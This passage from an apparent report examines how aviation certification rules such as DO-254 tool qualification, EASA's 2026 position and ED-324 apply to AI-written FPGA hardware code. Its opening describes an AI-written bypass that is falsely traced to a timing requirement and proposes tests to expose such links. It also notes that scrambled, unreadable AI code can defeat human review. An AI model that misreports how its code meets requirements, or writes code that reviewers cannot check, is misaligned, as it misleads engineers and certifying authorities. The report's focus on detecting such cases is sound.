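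A team can also test a link by changing the linked line. If the line implements the requirement, some test of that requirement should fail. No test of the ten-second limit would fail if the bypass were removed, which would show that the bypass was falsely linked to that requirement. Better still, the AI can record its reason for each part before writing it, as in stepwise refinement. Seres adds that a company should mark all AI-generated material and track whether a person has reviewed it.

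### Reviews of code that nobody can follow

A level A or B review must also show that the RTL covers its requirements and matches the conceptual design. For the largest designs in AIChipBench, this would take an engineer weeks of reading. If an AI rewrites the whole design to fix one bug, much of that review is out of date. A company can keep more of the review valid by letting the AI change only small parts of a reviewed design.

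Giving reviewers more time does not help if they cannot read the code. In the version of the cut-off that steps through scrambled bit patterns, the number 10,000 does not appear, so a reviewer cannot confirm the time limit by reading, and signing the review would defeat its purpose. The company could forbid this style in its coding standard. It could also have people review a readable version and run an equivalence check between that and the optimized one. The guidance does not mention this arrangement, so the company would need the authority's agreement first.

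Under the guidance, level C designs need only evidence that the RTL follows the design standards, not a review of its links to the requirements. Unreadable AI code is therefore less likely to be challenged at level C than at level A or B.

### Whether an AI's block counts as bought-in

Companies often buy ready-made blocks, such as a controller for a communication link. The guidance allows these blocks to be encrypted RTL, so it already permits some code that the aircraft maker's engineers cannot read, even at level A.

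But the company has to make up for this in other ways. It assesses whether the supplier verified the block properly, publishes its known errors and can show that it has worked reliably in similar applications. If anything is missing, the company has to do additional work based on DO-254. At levels A and B, the company may be unable to measure coverage inside the block. It can instead analyse which parts affect safety and what design errors they could contain, and then add requirements, protective features or tests.

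A block that an AI wrote for one project does not fit the definition, which requires a commercially available function with several users in a variety of applications. It also has no list of known errors and no history of use. The FAA's best practices describe a similar case as insufficient: a new block from a new company, with some documentation, no support and perhaps no earlier users. AI-written blocks that a supplier sells could eventually qualify, but the supplier would have to build up the same evidence as for any other product.

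When the company's own AI writes a block, the company should therefore treat that block as custom RTL. *Tool Qualification Issues for Airborne Electronic Hardware Programmable Logic Devices* (Fischler, Edel and colleagues, 2020), a study for the FAA, similarly recommends that developers treat publicly available blocks as advisory, take control of the code, and review and validate it themselves.

### Checking the output instead of qualifying the tool

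Tool qualification means gathering enough evidence about a tool to rely on its output. DO-254 has a flow chart for deciding when a company needs to do this, and three questions matter most for AI:

1. Does an independent check fully cover the tool's output? If so, the tool does not need qualification.
2. If not, is it a design tool for levels A to C, or a verification tool for level A or B? Other tools do not need qualification either.
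3. Does the tool have a relevant history of correct results? For design tools, the FAA accepts history only as supporting evidence.

An AI that writes RTL is a design tool because it can introduce errors. An AI that writes tests is a verification tool because it can fail to detect errors. The FAA prefers independent checks of a tool's output to other ways of assessing a tool. In one example from its best practices, a company verifies a synthesis tool's results with post-layout simulation and physical tests based on the requirements. Another example is running the same tests on two different simulators and comparing the results.

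These checks have to catch more kinds of error when an AI writes the RTL. A synthesis tool can only mistranslate RTL that people have already reviewed, whereas an AI works from a requirement and can misread it, omit part of it or add to it. The company has to justify that its checks cover the output well enough. For the cut-off, it could offer a proof against a reference that engineers wrote, along with physical tests. Justifying the checks would be much harder for a large controller with no reference.

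Current practice also depends on tools that seldom make mistakes. Fischler and colleagues found that companies commonly avoid qualifying synthesis and layout tools by reviewing the output and testing the finished device. They suspect that approval representatives accept this partly because qualification is impractical. Aerospace is too small a market to influence tool makers, and most experience with the tools comes from other industries. The study identified quite a few design flaws but traced none of them to a malfunction in a properly used design tool. Language models make mistakes even when used properly, so checks that have been enough for synthesis may not be enough for AI.

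The main risks identified in the study include incomplete timing constraints, incomplete resets, and designs with several clocks. Reset problems also occur in AI-written RTL, so these areas are sensible places for extra checks.

Qualifying a language model is even less practical than qualifying a synthesis tool. Seres, whose company sells AI tools for safety work, considers it currently infeasible under DO-330, the aviation standard for qualifying tools. A model's history of use is little help either, because the FAA generally ties that history to one version of a tool. A company that uses a newer version has to analyse what changed, and few customers of an AI provider could do that.

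The automotive rule follows the same logic, since a tool needs no qualification if later checks are very likely to catch its errors, which puts it at the lowest confidence level (TCL1). ISO 26262 grades confidence in those checks as high, medium or low, while the aviation rule depends on whether they cover the output completely. Carmakers can also qualify some tools through past use alone, which the FAA rules out for design tools. An aviation company must also satisfy a public authority, whereas ISO 26262 is not a law.

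Whether an AI that writes RTL counts as a tool or an author makes little practical difference, even though human engineers don't go through tool qualification. An author's RTL has to go through the full process of reviews and tests, and those same reviews and tests can serve as the independent check on a tool. Calling the AI a tool mainly adds the duties of recording its version and justifying that the checks are complete.

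### EASA's position in 2026

EASA (2026) applied this principle to AI in a paper for the aviation directors of the Asia-Pacific region. The paper proposes that when an approved organisation, such as a manufacturer, uses an AI tool, the aviation safety rules determine whether the tool needs qualification, based on the risk and the field of use. If the organisation fully and independently verifies the tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. If it relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

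For AI-written RTL, this is almost the same as the existing rule. A company could argue that the AI needs no qualification if it proves the cut-off's RTL against an independent reference, but not if it relies on the AI's own tests. The paper does not define "fully" or "independently", so it is unclear whether a second AI model counts as independent and how much testing is enough for a design that nobody can test completely.

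The paper contributes to an international discussion and does not change any rules. Most of it concerns AI that assists pilots and air traffic controllers or operates by itself. Some of its warnings also apply to design work, including that people may trust an AI too much and that a human "in the loop" is not enough. More detailed guidance on tools may follow. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027.

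### Machine-written HDL on the Airbus C295

Regulators have already accepted machine-written HDL at level A. According to MathWorks' *Airbus Defence and Space Achieves Civil Certification with DO-254 (DAL A) FPGAs*, Airbus engineers developed a flap control unit for the C295 aircraft, with all its complex hardware functions in FPGAs. They modeled and simulated the functions in Simulink, a block-diagram program, and generated the HDL automatically. EASA and the FAA certified the unit in early 2020. MathWorks, which makes Simulink, calls this the first safety-critical civil certification of its kind.

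The precedent shows that people do not have to type the RTL themselves, but not that they can skip verification. Airbus fully verified the hardware and found errors by reusing its tests as it combined the parts. The joint criteria also require written requirements above such a model, so the model cannot define its own correct behaviour. Model simulation counts as evidence only if engineers base it on those requirements.

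Unlike a language model, a code generator like the one Airbus used starts from a Simulink model that already specifies the behaviour, and translates each block by fixed rules. With the same version and settings, it produces the same HDL every time. As with a synthesis tool, other customers help to find its bugs. Engineers can review the Simulink model and trace each block to the lines generated from it.

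A language model that generates a circuit from an English sentence has to interpret ambiguous phrases such as "after 10 seconds". Even if its settings make its output repeatable, a small change to the wording could produce a different circuit.

A company can stay closer to the precedent by having an AI draft the Simulink model. Engineers would review the model against the written requirements, and a conventional generator would produce the HDL. The AI could still misread a requirement, but engineers would look for the mistake in a block diagram rather than in thousands of lines of RTL. The C295 did not involve an AI-drafted model, so the company would have to convince the authority that its review was thorough enough.

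### A separate standard for AI-written hardware

Industry could instead develop a new standard for AI-written hardware and ask regulators to accept it in place of DO-254. EASA and the FAA began working with industry in 2019 on joint criteria for such proposals and arrived at 20. A new standard must, for example, ensure that requirements are complete, detect unintended functions, and either qualify tools or independently catch their errors.

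The route is slow, and a company cannot take it alone. EASA and FAA's *How to consider the Abstraction Layer within the current regulatory framework* (2024) sets out the steps. Industry bodies nominate a public standard, and a working group with the authorities compares it with the criteria. The participants study how the standard works in practice, find ways to close any gaps, and try it in real certification projects. The regulators would write new guidance recognising the standard only after these steps. They do not plan to apply the criteria to individual products, because the results could be inconsistent.

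The working group tried the criteria on ISO 26262 and called the assessment very successful, meaning that the method worked. That result doesn't make car electronics acceptable in aircraft. EASA slides list two of the group's three reports as published. The third appears to be the report on the ISO 26262 trial, so outsiders can't see which gaps the trial found.

The criteria also explicitly exclude artificial intelligence and machine learning. The stated reason is that these need new methods of "learning assurance", which suggests that the regulators had trained models aboard aircraft in mind. A standard for ordinary AI-written RTL might still fit, especially if it relied on proofs and independent tests. But the exclusion does not distinguish between using AI to write hardware and running it aboard aircraft, so the standard's supporters would have to settle this with the regulators first.

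A company with one product can propose its own method for that product and agree the details with the authority. This takes less time than developing a new standard, but the next company gets no automatic right to use the same method.

### AI carried aboard

A new aviation standard for AI, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers aircraft systems and equipment that contain machine learning, such as a neural network that recognises a runway in camera images. It addresses functions that are learned from training data and may behave unexpectedly in new situations. It will not settle how to check AI-written RTL. Like ISO/PAS 8800 for cars, it does not apply to the motor cut-off, because the cut-off contains no trained model.

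Some devices will need both kinds of evidence. If an AI writes the RTL for an FPGA that runs the runway detector, the company would use ED-324 to show that the detector recognises runways well enough, and DO-254 to show that the FPGA carries out its calculations correctly.

ED-324 is also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two organisations developing it, aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, with supporting information and example applications expected in mid-2027.
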